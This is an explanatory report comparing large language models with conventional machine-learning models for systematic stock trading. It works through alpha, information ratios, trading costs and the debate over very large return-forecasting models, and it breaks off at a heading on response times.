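# Do Frontier Large Language Models Give Traders an Edge over Traditional Machine Learning?

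## Trading edge and the places a language model can enter

Systematic trading means buying and selling financial assets by rules that a computer applies to data. Firms that trade this way have used statistics for decades and, more recently, machine-learning models that are small by modern AI standards. These models take a table of numbers about each stock and return a forecast. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from large amounts of text. Since about 2023, researchers have tried them on nearly every task in a trading firm, from scoring headlines to placing orders, and many of those experiments made money on paper. It is harder to tell whether an LLM earns anything that a cheap conventional model would have missed, and answering that requires a few ideas from portfolio management.

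### Return, factor exposure and alpha

A portfolio can make money even if its manager has no skill. If the stock market rises 10% in a year, a handful of stocks picked at random will probably rise too. A portfolio's factor exposure is how strongly it moves with the market, or with a style such as growth, small size or momentum (stocks that have recently done well). Alpha is the part of the return that these exposures do not explain.

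Suppose a fund returns 14% in a year when the stock market returns 10% and Treasury bills, the usual stand-in for a riskless investment, pay 4%. The fund has beaten Treasury bills by 10 points. It moves one for one with the market, so market exposure accounts for 6 of those points (10 − 4). The fund also leans towards growth companies, with an exposure of 0.6. Growth stocks beat the market by 5 points that year, which accounts for another 3 points (0.6 × 5). The remaining point is the alpha. A client who compared the fund with a market index would have seen it win by 4 points, although a low-cost growth index fund could have supplied 3 of them.

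Analysts estimate the exposures by regression, usually on daily returns:

return above Treasury bills = alpha + (exposure × factor return, summed over the factors) + noise

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of LLMs that trade US stocks, uses four factors, each the difference between two returns. The market factor is SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus Treasury bills. The size factor is small companies minus SPY, and the growth factor is the Nasdaq 100 minus SPY. The momentum factor is the best third of the benchmark's stocks minus the worst third, ranked by their returns from six months to one month earlier.

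A trading edge is alpha that a trader can expect to earn again and that remains after trading costs. Raw returns are a poor measure of it. The 56 large US companies in Wang's benchmark, held in equal amounts without a model, returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for SPY. Part of that gap is hindsight, because the list holds companies that were large in 2026 and had therefore done well in the meantime. Choosing only from this list would have made any trader, human or machine, look skilled in 2020.

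The regression removes much of this overstatement, but its estimates of alpha are imprecise. Wang's tests used about a year of daily returns, and the alphas had a median standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to reach roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck.

### Signals, Sharpe ratios and trading costs

Most systematic strategies start from a signal, a number assigned to each asset at a given time to predict its return relative to other assets. The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between the signal and the returns that follow. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for a useless one. RankIC correlates their ranks instead, so a few extreme returns do not dominate the result.

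ICs are small in practice. *QuantBench* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested dozens of conventional models on Chinese and US stocks, and most of the models that worked at all had ICs between 0.02 and 0.06. The square of a correlation is the share of variation explained, so a signal with an IC of 0.05 explains 0.25% of the variation in returns. Nearly all the rest is noise, which limits how much any model can learn from past prices.

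The Sharpe ratio measures the portfolio's performance rather than the signal's. It is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, usually scaled to a year. A fund that beats Treasury bills by 8 percentage points a year with a volatility of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Returns from market exposure count in full, so a rising market inflates the ratio, and it is very noisy over short periods. Across the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang's study started with, the 95% interval around a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide.

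Turnover, the share of a portfolio that a trader replaces in a given period, determines trading costs. Each trade incurs commission, part of the spread between the buying and selling prices, slippage (the difference between the price the trader expected and the price they got), and market impact (the price movement caused by the order itself). Wang's benchmark charges 5 basis points (bp, hundredths of a percentage point) per trade plus a tenth of the overnight price gap. For market impact, it adds the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. An order for 1% of average daily volume in a stock with 2% daily volatility would therefore cost another 20 bp (2% × √0.01).

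Small trading costs, paid daily, can greatly reduce a year's return. In an example from *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a strategy that gains 0.30% a day returns 112.73% over 252 trading days, but only 65.45% if poor liquidity costs it 10 basis points (bp) a day. That cost is realistic for small companies: Zhang and Zhang estimate that over five days in October 2025, the median cost across Russell 2000 stocks was about 10 bp and the mean about 20 bp. A portfolio that paid 10 bp only once a month would lose about 1.2 percentage points a year.

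### The conventional pipeline

*From Deep Learning to LLMs* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a systematic strategy into data processing, prediction, portfolio optimisation and order execution, with a monitor that feeds results back to the earlier steps. Suppose a firm trades 500 stocks once a month. It collects prices, trading volumes and company accounts, then corrects errors and fills gaps. It then computes features, such as each stock's six-month return or its earnings relative to its price, and puts them on a common scale. The result is a table with a row for each stock in each month and a column for each feature. A further column records the stock's return in the following month.

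A forecasting model learns to predict that last number from the others. The simplest common choice is ridge regression, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. It picks the weights that minimise

Σ (actual return − forecast)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The second term penalises large weights. A higher λ pulls them towards zero, which makes the model less likely to fit a pattern that arose by chance.

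Boosted trees can capture effects that depend on a combination of features, such as momentum that exists only among small companies. Ridge regression misses such an effect unless someone has built the combination into a feature. A decision tree sorts stocks into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company is small or whether the stock rose over the last six months, and forecasts each stock's return as the average past return of the stocks in its group. Boosting builds many shallow trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard programs.

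A small neural network passes the features through a few layers of weighted sums and simple curves, and can fit smoother relationships. One widely used type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes a stock's history one day at a time and keeps a running summary.

All of these models get worse over time. Wang and colleagues compared retraining schedules for a model on US stocks from 2021 to 2023 and found that retraining every three months worked best and never retraining worked worst. These models are small enough for a firm to refit them often.

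The forecasts then go to an optimiser, which chooses how much of each stock to hold. It balances expected return against risk, usually within limits, such as a limit on exposure to any one sector. Execution software splits large orders into smaller ones and spreads them over time to reduce market impact.

Such a pipeline can look superb before trading costs. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) used CatBoost to forecast daily US stock returns. The model's out-of-sample R², the share of return variation predicted on data not used for fitting, was slightly below zero, and it got the direction right only about 51% of the time. Yet its ranking of the stocks was useful. With daily rebalancing and no costs deducted, a long–short portfolio, which buys the highest-ranked stocks and sells short the lowest-ranked, earned between 42% and 47% a year with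 Sharpe ratios of 5.7 to 6.7. In a scenario with costs of 40 bp, every model in the paper's cost tables had a negative Sharpe ratio, and at 20 bp only some stayed positive. The conventional model is therefore hard to beat before costs, but much of that profit may have been impossible to collect.

### Three uses of a language model

An LLM rarely replaces this whole pipeline. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, reviewed 20 LLM trading systems and found that all of them produce signals, but only two treat every stage from signal design to risk control as a core function. They regard this as a shortcoming and want future systems tested all the way from signal to executed trade, though they think optimisers, execution programs and risk rules can stay conventional. An LLM can enter the pipeline at three places, and each calls for a different comparison.

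**Turning text into a signal.** News, company filings and transcripts of calls with investors have to be scored before they fit into a table of numbers, and an LLM can do the scoring. In one system that Zhang and Zhang describe, a GPT-3 model answered 27 fixed questions about each company's annual report and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The rest of the system was ordinary machine learning, with a linear regression that used the scores as features to rank the stocks. The natural comparison is with a method that scores the same text using less computation, such as a list of positive and negative words or FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text. A firm would also want to know how the same pipeline performs without any text.

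**Choosing the trades.** An LLM trading agent is a program that gives an LLM market information and carries out the orders it returns. In Wang's benchmark, the agent acts after every fifth market close. Its prompt describes the state of the market, the current portfolio and each of the 56 stocks, with recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines per stock. The LLM returns a list of purchases and sales, which is empty if it chooses no trades. The agent may hold at most ten stocks and cannot sell short. Because the LLM makes both the forecast and the portfolio decision, a good result may come from better stock picking or from holding less cash while prices rise. A fair comparison requires a conventional model with the same data, stocks, costs and limits.

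**Designing signals for a smaller model.** The LLM can also work as a researcher, proposing formulas such as the negative of the last five days' return divided by recent volatility. A program tests each formula in a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on historical data, and the LLM uses the score to revise its proposal. RD-Agent(Q), one of the systems in the survey by Hua and colleagues, alternates in this way between improving the formulas and improving the forecasting model that uses them. Once the formulas are final, a boosted-tree model can trade on them at its usual speed without calling an LLM again. The alternatives to the LLM are human researchers and automatic search methods, such as evolutionary algorithms, that mutate formulas and keep the best. A fair comparison gives each the same number of attempts, because anyone who tests enough formulas will find one that did well by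 luck.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) similarly distinguishes "Trader Agents", which make buy and sell decisions, from "Alpha Miner Agents", which look for signals, but it treats the miners as a subset of the traders because they often supply the traders with signals. That grouping suits a study of security failures, but it hides differences that matter when asking about edge. An LLM can be compared with a traditional model at reading news, managing a portfolio or assisting with research, and an LLM that does better at one of these tasks could easily do worse at another.

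### Accuracy, breadth and the information ratio

A trader can improve a strategy by forecasting better or by making more forecasts. In 1989 Richard Grinold combined the two in what he called the fundamental law of active management. It concerns the information ratio (IR), which is alpha divided by the volatility of alpha, or roughly a Sharpe ratio with the factor exposures taken out. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Estimation Error and the "Fundamental Law of Active Management"*, give the law as

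IR ≈ IC × √N

where N, the breadth, is the number of independent bets a year.

Let σ be the volatility of the part of a stock's return that the factors do not explain. A bet guided by the signal gains about IC × σ on average, and its outcomes scatter around that average by about σ. Over N independent bets, the expected gain grows to N × IC × σ, but the scatter grows only to √N × σ because good and bad luck partly cancel. The expected gain divided by the scatter is therefore IC × √N.

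A fast, weak model with an IC of 0.02 that makes 500 independent bets a year has an IR of 0.02 × √500, or about 0.45. A slow, accurate model with an IC of 0.05 that makes only 80 bets has an IR of 0.05 × √80, also about 0.45. As a rule of thumb, *Exploring Classic Quantitative Strategies* (2022) rates an IR from 0.40 to 0.60 as "quite good". So a model that is too slow or too expensive to score every stock every day can still match a fast one if its forecasts are accurate enough. An LLM would usually have to compete this way, by making fewer but better forecasts.

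Trading costs shift the comparison further towards accuracy. Suppose σ is 8% over the life of each bet, and buying and later selling cost 10 bp in total. Costs then reduce the expected gain per bet from 16 bp to 6 bp for the weak model and from 40 bp to 30 bp for the accurate one. Their IRs after costs are about 0.17 and 0.34.

Even a good information ratio (IR) takes a long time to confirm. The gap between a true alpha and zero, in standard errors, is roughly the IR times the square root of the number of years. At an IR of 0.45, it takes about 20 years to reach two standard errors. Zhang and Zhang complain that most LLM studies cover very short periods, some only a few weeks or months.

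The formula deserves some suspicion, mostly because of the word "independent". Michaud and colleagues assign a breadth of one to a firm that ranks 500 stocks by earnings yield alone, because it has only one source of information. *Quant 4.0* (2023) describes a trade-off between IC and breadth: a trader who loosens the threshold for acting on a signal makes more bets, but more of them are false alarms and the IC falls. Grinold's derivation also assumes that the IC stays constant, like the house's edge at roulette. Michaud and colleagues object that an investor's IC drifts and may turn negative, in which case more bets make results worse. To account for this, *Active Risk and Information Ratio* estimates the IR as the average IC divided by the standard deviation of the IC over time. Portfolio rules also matter, and CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* includes a "transfer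 coefficient" for how much of a forecast the portfolio can reflect under restrictions such as a ban on short selling.

QuantBench tested an LSTM and XGBoost on Chinese stocks, using a feature set called Alpha101. The LSTM had an IC of 0.048 and XGBoost had 0.023, but their annual returns were almost the same, at 24.3% and 24.6%, and XGBoost had the slightly higher Sharpe ratio. IC measures how well a model ranks every stock, while the strategy held only the top 300, so the LSTM's extra accuracy may have been in ranking stocks that the portfolio never bought. The law is useful for rough comparisons, but a higher IC does not guarantee a larger profit.

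### The test for an added edge

A firm that already runs a good conventional model gains little from learning that an LLM beat the stock market. It needs the answer to a narrower question: does the LLM add alpha, after costs, to what a good conventional model already earns? The regression used earlier can answer it if the conventional model's return goes in as one more factor:

LLM strategy's net return = added alpha + b × conventional model's net return + factor exposures + noise

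If the added alpha is positive, the LLM has found something that the conventional model missed.

This can lead to a different conclusion from comparing the two models directly. The best mix of two strategies with uncorrelated alphas has an information ratio (IR) of √(IR₁² + IR₂²). A firm whose conventional model has an IR of 0.45 can therefore reach about 0.49 by adding an uncorrelated LLM strategy with an IR of 0.20. An LLM strategy with an IR of 0.45 would add nothing if it made the same bets as the existing model.

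Published studies often don't apply this test. Zhang and Zhang criticize the many that compare a new LLM method only with other LLM methods, and they suspect that simple technical-analysis rules could match some of the reported gains. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, calls for naive forecasts, factor models and trend-following benchmarks, so that researchers do not overstate what language adds. The comparison must also be free of look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the time of the trade. An LLM can introduce look-ahead if it has memorized information about the period. The costs must include running the LLM. A bill of $100,000 a year lowers the return of a $10 million fund by one percentage point, which equals the entire alpha in the growth fund example, and that of a $1 billion fund by a hundredth of a point.

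## Theory: how complex a model noisy returns can support

Conventional return models are small partly because past returns contain little for a larger model to learn. Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, compares the roughly 30,000 parameters of a well-known family of return-forecasting networks with the trillion or more of a leading LLM. A classically trained statistician would expect a model with a trillion parameters to fail badly on stock returns, and financial economists have debated since at least 2023 whether that is right. The debate applies to LLMs only indirectly, because an LLM learns its parameters from text and may need very few more to turn what it reads into a forecast.

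### Why returns are hard to learn from

The predictable part of a return is tiny. A signal with an information coefficient (IC) of 0.05 explains about 0.25% of the variation in returns, and Laguerre (2026) notes in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that return forecasts rarely explain more than 5%. Competition keeps predictability low because traders who find an obvious pattern trade on it until most of it is gone.

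The history of returns is also short. The usual monthly series for the US stock market begins in 1926, which gives about 1,200 observations, and many of the variables that might predict returns move slowly. The ratio of dividends to prices can stay high for years, so a decade of monthly data may contain only one episode of high dividend yields. Measuring more often hardly helps. Nagel (2025) points out in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that a slow variable has nearly the same value on every day of a month, so the total span of the data is what matters. Forecasting thousands of individual stocks adds observations, but they are not all independent, because many stocks fall together in a crash.

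The relations between predictors and returns also change over time. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) reports results for one market-timing strategy over separate 15-year periods. Its average monthly return was about 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019, against 4% over the full sample. Because the forecast sets the size of the position, these returns are useful mainly for comparing periods. Training on a longer history provides more data, but some of it reflects relations that no longer hold.

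### How long skill takes to detect

The same noise makes it slow to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. Averaging over N years divides the yearly volatility of alpha by √N, so the t-statistic, the number of standard errors between the estimated alpha and zero, is on average

t = IR × √N

Researchers usually ask for a t-statistic of about 2. Reaching it takes 4 years of returns at an information ratio of 1, 16 years at 0.5, and 100 years at 0.2.

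Sixteen years is optimistic, because the t-statistic only averages 2 by then, and bad luck would leave about half of all such strategies below the threshold. Detecting four out of five would take about 32 years. Using daily returns doesn't help, because they make the estimate of volatility more precise but not the estimate of the average return. Making more independent bets shortens the time needed by raising the IR. A very fast trader with an IR of 4 could confirm it in three months.

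### Bias, variance and the ridge penalty

A forecasting model makes errors for three reasons, and its expected squared error is their sum:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of the return that nobody could have forecast. Bias is the error caused by a model too simple to represent the true relation. Variance is how much the forecast would change if the model had been trained on a different sample from the same market. Adding parameters usually reduces bias but raises variance, which is called the bias–variance trade-off.

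Because returns are noisy, the variance from estimating a model can quickly outweigh the gain from adding predictors. Consider an ordinary regression with P predictors and T independent observations, where c = P/T. In the formula that Coqueret and Laguerre use, estimation adds σ² × c/(1 − c) to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. If the predictors together could explain a share R² of the variation, the regression beats a forecast of zero only when c is smaller than R². At an R² of 0.25%, the regression needs 400 independent observations per coefficient just to match the zero forecast. Fifteen predictors that jointly explained 1% of the variation in the market's monthly return would need 1,500 months of data, or 125 years.

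Ridge regression lowers this cost by shrinking the coefficients. Put the features in a table S with T rows and P columns, and the returns in a column R. The ridge coefficients are

β̂(z) = (S′S/T + zI)⁻¹ S′R/T

where I is the identity matrix and z is the strength of the penalty. (It equals the λ of the earlier formula divided by T.) To see the effect, replace the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, each with its own variance d². Ridge multiplies the ordinary regression coefficient of each combination by d²/(d² + z). With z = 1, a combination with a variance of 1 keeps half of its coefficient, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps about 1%.

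The sum of these fractions gives the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how many parameters the model really uses:

EDF = 1 + Σ d²/(d² + z)

The 1 is for the intercept, which ridge does not penalise. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give the example of a model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty. It has about one effective degree of freedom, compared with 16 for an unpenalised regression on 15 predictors. Sample length also limits complexity. Twelve months of data can vary in at most 12 directions, so a model trained on them has at most 12 effective degrees of freedom, whether it has 20 features or 12,000.

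### Double descent

As the number of features approaches the number of observations, the variance term grows sharply. When the two are equal, only one set of coefficients fits the training data perfectly, and it must fit all the noise as well. Classical statistics mostly did not consider models with more features than observations.

Past that point, the model is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than observations, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. "Ridgeless" regression, the limit of ridge as the penalty goes to zero, picks the set with the smallest coefficients. Adding features allows perfect fits with even smaller coefficients, so the forecasts vary less. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the estimation variance is σ²/(c − 1), which is ten times the noise variance at c = 1.1, about a ninth of it at c = 10 and a thousandth at c =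 1,000. As parameters are added, the error therefore falls, rises and falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. Kelly points to image and language models, where networks that fit their training data exactly also perform best on new data.

However, a falling error is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. Guo and colleagues show that the second descent appears even when no feature has any predictive power, because the coefficients shrink towards zero and forecasts near zero avoid large errors.

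The formula also shows how much signal a model with no penalty (a ridgeless model) would need to beat a forecast of zero. Let b² be the variance of the predictable part of the return. The ridgeless model's error beyond the noise is σ²/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c) × b², and the zero forecast's is b². The ridgeless model's error is lower only if b²/σ² exceeds c/(c − 1), which is always greater than 1. The predictable part of the return would therefore need a larger variance than the noise, which means an R² above 50%. Real features are correlated and differ in variance, which can relax the condition, but a typical return R² is a hundred times too small.

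### The case for very large models

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that larger models should earn more. In the paper's reasoning, a small model is certain to be wrong because nobody knows the true relation between predictors and returns, and each added feature lets a model approximate that relation more closely.

Kelly and his coauthors judge models by trading profits. Squared error penalises a forecast of the wrong size, but a trader can rescale a position, so a badly scaled forecast can still make money if it tends to be high before good months. In their theory, the expected return of a market-timing strategy rises steadily with the number of features. Its volatility spikes when the number of features equals the number of observations, then falls. The Sharpe ratio therefore keeps rising once features outnumber observations, and Kelly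 recommends using as many features as one can compute.

The result depends on whether the smaller model leaves out relevant features. In *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University, 양 (2025) reports that when the analyst already has every relevant feature, the theoretical Sharpe ratio tends to fall as complexity rises.

Kelly and colleagues tested the theory on the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They used 15 predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio, inflation, interest rates and the previous month's market return. To make each "random Fourier feature", they multiplied the predictors by random weights, added them up and took the sine of the total. They made up to 12,000 features, each with new random weights. This is equivalent to a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer learns. They then used ridge regression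 to fit the features to just 12 months of returns and forecast the next month's return, repeating this each month. The forecast set the size of the position in the market.

The largest models did best. Their annual Sharpe ratio was about 0.4 before trading costs, and their alpha relative to holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) found the same pattern in every asset class they tried, including with fewer than 20 observations and tens of thousands of predictors. Kelly recommends including every plausible predictor, letting the model combine them in non-linear ways, and applying shrinkage. He adds that the result does not justify adding arbitrary predictors.

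Related work on picking individual stocks uses much more data. Kelly's slides describe models built from 130 characteristics of US stocks between 1963 and 2021. AQR, the investment firm where Kelly works, estimates that complex models improve stock selection by 50–100% over a simple linear approach. AQR manages money with such methods, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

### Forecasts as averages of recent returns

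In *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, Brown (2025) counts at least six papers that challenged the findings. Nagel's is the most damaging because it explains where the profits came from.

Nagel rearranged the algebra of the ridgeless forecast. Let s be this month's features and S the table of features in the training window. When there are more features than observations, the forecast equals

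w₁ × latest return + w₂ × the return before it + … , with weights w′ = s′S′(SS′)⁻¹

So the forecast is a weighted combination of the returns in the training window. The weights depend only on the features, and they are larger for months whose features resemble the current ones. This holds for any regression with more features than observations. With random Fourier features, the similarity between this month and an earlier one is close to

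exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors)

in the setting that Kelly and colleagues used. A month at a squared distance of 0.25 scores 0.61 and one at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.14. The inverse matrix then adjusts for training months that resemble one another.

With a century of training data, the model could sensibly forecast by finding earlier months when dividend yields, interest rates and inflation were much as they are now, and averaging the returns that followed. With only 12 months, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one, because the predictors move slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all the past months look less similar to the current one and the position shrinks, so the strategy also takes less risk in turbulent times.

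Nagel built a crude imitation of the 12,000-feature model. It weights the last 12 monthly returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the recent variance of the predictors. Measured against the market, this rule had an information ratio of 0.39 over the sample, versus 0.26 for the large model. Adding the rule to the regression as a factor removed about two-thirds of the large model's alpha, and what remained had a t-statistic of 0.9. Nearly all of both strategies' gains came before 1980.

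Nagel tested whether the large model had learned momentum from the returns. He added simulated noise to the real market returns so that high months tended to precede low ones, which turned momentum into reversal, and trained the model again. A model that learns from returns should have stopped following recent gains, or bet against them. This one still gave recent returns positive weights, and its IR fell to −0.19. The loss is only borderline significant, with a t-statistic of −1.8, but the weights are stronger evidence because the formula for them contains no returns.

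He also did the reverse, keeping the real returns and randomly flipping the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises. This destroys most of any information the predictors held about returns, but preserves how slowly they move and when they are volatile. The IR barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.23.

Theory gives a further reason for doubt. A model with 12,000 relevant features and 12 monthly observations can learn about only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which those features vary. Under assumptions that match the original paper's numerical examples, Nagel calculates that such a model could reach an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.02, and only 0.10 even with no noise.

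### The historical average as a rival

Guo and colleagues compared the large model with a simpler forecast, the average return of the past 12 months. They proved that if none of the features has predictive power, the best ridge penalty is infinite. Every coefficient except the intercept is then zero, and the forecast is the average of the training sample. Kelly and colleagues had left the intercept out of their regressions. Guo and colleagues restored it and compared the strategies' Sharpe ratios, again before trading costs.

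| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Timing by the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen from past data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The average has a lower squared error than the large models, whose out-of-sample R² against it is about −0.01. Their Sharpe ratios are nearly equal, and since 1975 an investor would have done better holding the market than timing it. Adding the average-based strategy to the regression as a factor reduces the unpenalised model's t-statistic from 3.2 to 1.5.

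When the penalty was chosen using past data, the model's median effective degrees of freedom were 2.5 out of a possible 12, and the heaviest available penalty was selected in 48% of months. The penalty had reduced a model with 12,000 features to something close to a single number. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found a correlation of 97.5% between the 12-month average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised random-feature model.

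Guo and colleagues then gave the model predictors from other, randomly chosen dates, which can't contain information about the following month. The real predictors produced a lower Sharpe ratio than about two-thirds of the randomly chosen ones.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, argue that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They answer the challenges one by one, and several of their answers are persuasive.

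They say they left out the intercept deliberately, because a model with one picks up the market's well-known momentum and ends up highly correlated with it. Guo and colleagues answer that the features had non-zero averages and could therefore act as an intercept anyway. When they removed those averages, the Sharpe ratio of the preferred specification fell from 0.46 to 0.12. But their conclusion is more one-sided than their results for the original specification, where the model's alpha beyond the historical average has a t-statistic of 1.8 to 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

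Another critic, Daniel Buncic, had found that small models outperform large ones if one averages their forecasts over many random draws of features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud reply, correctly, that an average of many small models is in effect one large model. This reply and their own distinction between "nominal" and "effective" complexity both imply that the parameter count of 12,000 is a poor measure of how much the model learned, so the two sides now agree on that point.

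They also ran a placebo test. Artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones, but had no connection with returns, lost the forecasting power. Nagel objects that these placebos had constant volatility, so they removed the volatility timing as well. His own sign-flipping test preserves it. His test seems better matched, although the volatility pattern it keeps could contain some genuine information about returns.

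Kelly and Malamud object to the reversal experiment, arguing that changing only the returns naturally breaks the link between predictors and returns that the model had captured. That would explain a model that stopped making money, but it doesn't easily explain one that kept buying after gains when gains now tended to precede losses and last month's return was among its inputs. Lastly, they argue that Nagel's simple rule is a "distillation" that he could write down only after studying the large model. This argument has some merit, since a complicated model that leads people to a good simple rule has been useful. But the 12-month average can be written down without studying the large model, and it explains the returns about as well.

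The evidence is therefore against the claim that a model can learn to time the market from 12 months of data. The broader case for large models still holds, and Nagel accepts that a model with many plausible predictors and proper shrinkage will often beat an arbitrary small one. He also distinguishes stock selection from market timing. In stock selection, random-feature models trained on 360 months did much better than those trained on 12, as one would expect if they were really learning, whereas in the market-timing tests the shortest window did best.

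### Learning from weak signals

If most predictors are nearly useless individually, the choice of method matters more than the number of parameters. *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) examines which methods can still improve on a forecast of zero in the extreme case where that forecast is, to a first approximation, the best possible.

When no predictor stands out, ridge regression can still use many faint signals, over a wide range of penalties, because it keeps every predictor at a small weight and lets the signals add up. Lasso, a popular relative that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, can't do this. It sets most weights to exactly zero and keeps the predictors that stand out, so when none does, the best-tuned lasso drops them all and forecasts zero. Standard cross-validation, which tests candidate penalties on held-out data, still finds a good penalty for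 ridge in these conditions.

Their simulations show the same pattern in larger models. Random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the data, beat a forecast of zero, while boosted trees did worse than that forecast. Neural networks did well with a ridge-style penalty and poorly with a lasso-style one. The boosted-tree result is a concern for the many firms that use these models, though CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, ranked US stocks usefully before costs in tests by Rahimikia and colleagues.

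Shen and Xiu also consider an analyst who already has a model with strong predictors. Using ridge to predict that model's errors from a large set of weak extra predictors improves the forecast. A firm could add LLM features to an existing model in the same way, and the improvement would measure what the LLM had added.

Laguerre gives a minimum penalty for random-feature models like the one in the dispute. Below it, the model predicts worse than a forecast of zero, however strong the signal is. Above it, the model predicts better than zero if the signal is strong enough, and a weaker signal requires a heavier penalty. These requirements are stricter when relations change between training and use, and if the signal also weakens, the resulting distortion grows with the number of features. Models that meet the requirements can still be profitable, since portfolios that used Laguerre's minimum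 penalty beat a short-term reversal benchmark.

### When the capacity comes from text

All the models so far had to learn from returns. An LLM learns mostly from text, where the signal is far stronger. The next word of a sentence is often easy to guess, and there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. An LLM can therefore tell a profit warning from a routine announcement before it is fitted to any return data. Only the parameters later fitted to returns add to the estimation variance of a return forecast, even if the LLM has a trillion others fitted to text.

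The argument for LLMs is strongest when traders can use their output without estimating any parameters from returns. For example, if an LLM labels headlines "good", "bad" or "neutral", a trader can buy the stocks with good headlines and sell those with bad ones. Turning the labels into a return forecast requires estimating only one coefficient. The argument also applies to changing markets, because that coefficient can be re-estimated on recent data while the meaning of "profit warning" stays much the same.

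The advantage shrinks as the mapping gains coefficients to estimate. Many researchers use an LLM's embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text inside the model, and fit returns to it. Suppose an embedding has 4,096 numbers and the training data cover 500 stocks for 120 months, or 60,000 rows. An unpenalised regression would add about 7.3% of the noise variance to the squared error, while the signal could reduce the error by perhaps 0.25%. The added error is 29 times the largest possible gain, even if every row were independent. If the LLM instead answered 27 fixed questions about each company, like the annual-report system described earlier, a regression on its answers would add 0.045%, less than a fifth of the possible gain.

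Forecasting the market as a whole is harder, because 120 months provide only 120 rows. With 4,096 features, the regression has far more parameters than observations, so Nagel's algebra applies and the forecast is a combination of the 120 past returns, with more weight on months when the news was similar. News tends to be similar in neighbouring months, so an embedding model with a short window could easily become a momentum strategy that only appears to use the news. Comparing its forecasts with the 12-month average return would be a simple way to check.

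A ridge penalty can make a large embedding usable, but only if the useful information lies in the directions where the features vary most, because ridge shrinks the other directions more. Embeddings vary mostly with subject matter, such as whether a text is about oil or banking. If the difference between mildly and seriously bad news for a company is a minor direction, the penalty will remove much of it along with the noise. In an extreme case in Laguerre's theory, where the true coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, the random-feature model never beats a zero forecast. Pretraining on text helps to the extent that it has already made the differences that matter for prices large. Asking the LLM a specific question is another way to enlarge them.

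Fine-tuning, which continues an LLM's training on new examples, can bring the noise problem back. If the examples pair headlines with subsequent returns, millions or billions of parameters can be adjusted to fit the noise in those returns. Early stopping and limits on which parameters may change reduce the effective degrees of freedom, so a careful fine-tune may have few. Fine-tuning on human judgements of whether news is good or bad avoids most of the problem, because those labels are much less noisy than returns.

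Training on other numerical data can also help. AQR reports that a model trained on stocks worldwide predicts returns in a single country better than a model trained on that country alone, even when the worldwide model was trained without that country's data. Time series foundation models extend this idea by pretraining on large collections of numerical series. The benefit depends on how much those series have in common with returns, and series such as electricity demand or web traffic are far more predictable than returns.

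Choosing among LLM set-ups by their backtested returns is a kind of fitting, even though no coefficients are estimated. If a researcher tries 100 worthless prompts and their results are independent, the best can be expected to show a t-statistic of about 2.5. In a five-year backtest that corresponds to an IR of 1.1, well above what a good real strategy achieves.

Escaping the noise problem doesn't guarantee a profit either, because an LLM may judge correctly that a headline is good news after the price has already risen. Whether its reading contains anything that prices don't yet reflect depends on what other traders have already acted on, and can only be tested with returns. The safest test uses returns from after the LLM's training cutoff, which it can't have memorised, but this leaves a short sample. With one year of such returns, a strategy needs an IR of 2 to reach a t-statistic of 2.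 A strategy with an IR of 0.5 would need 16 years.

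## Measurements of speed and running cost

Even when an LLM interprets news correctly, its output helps a trader only if it arrives before others have moved the price and the resulting trades earn more than the model costs to run. A ten-second delay rules out some strategies but doesn't affect others.

### Response times

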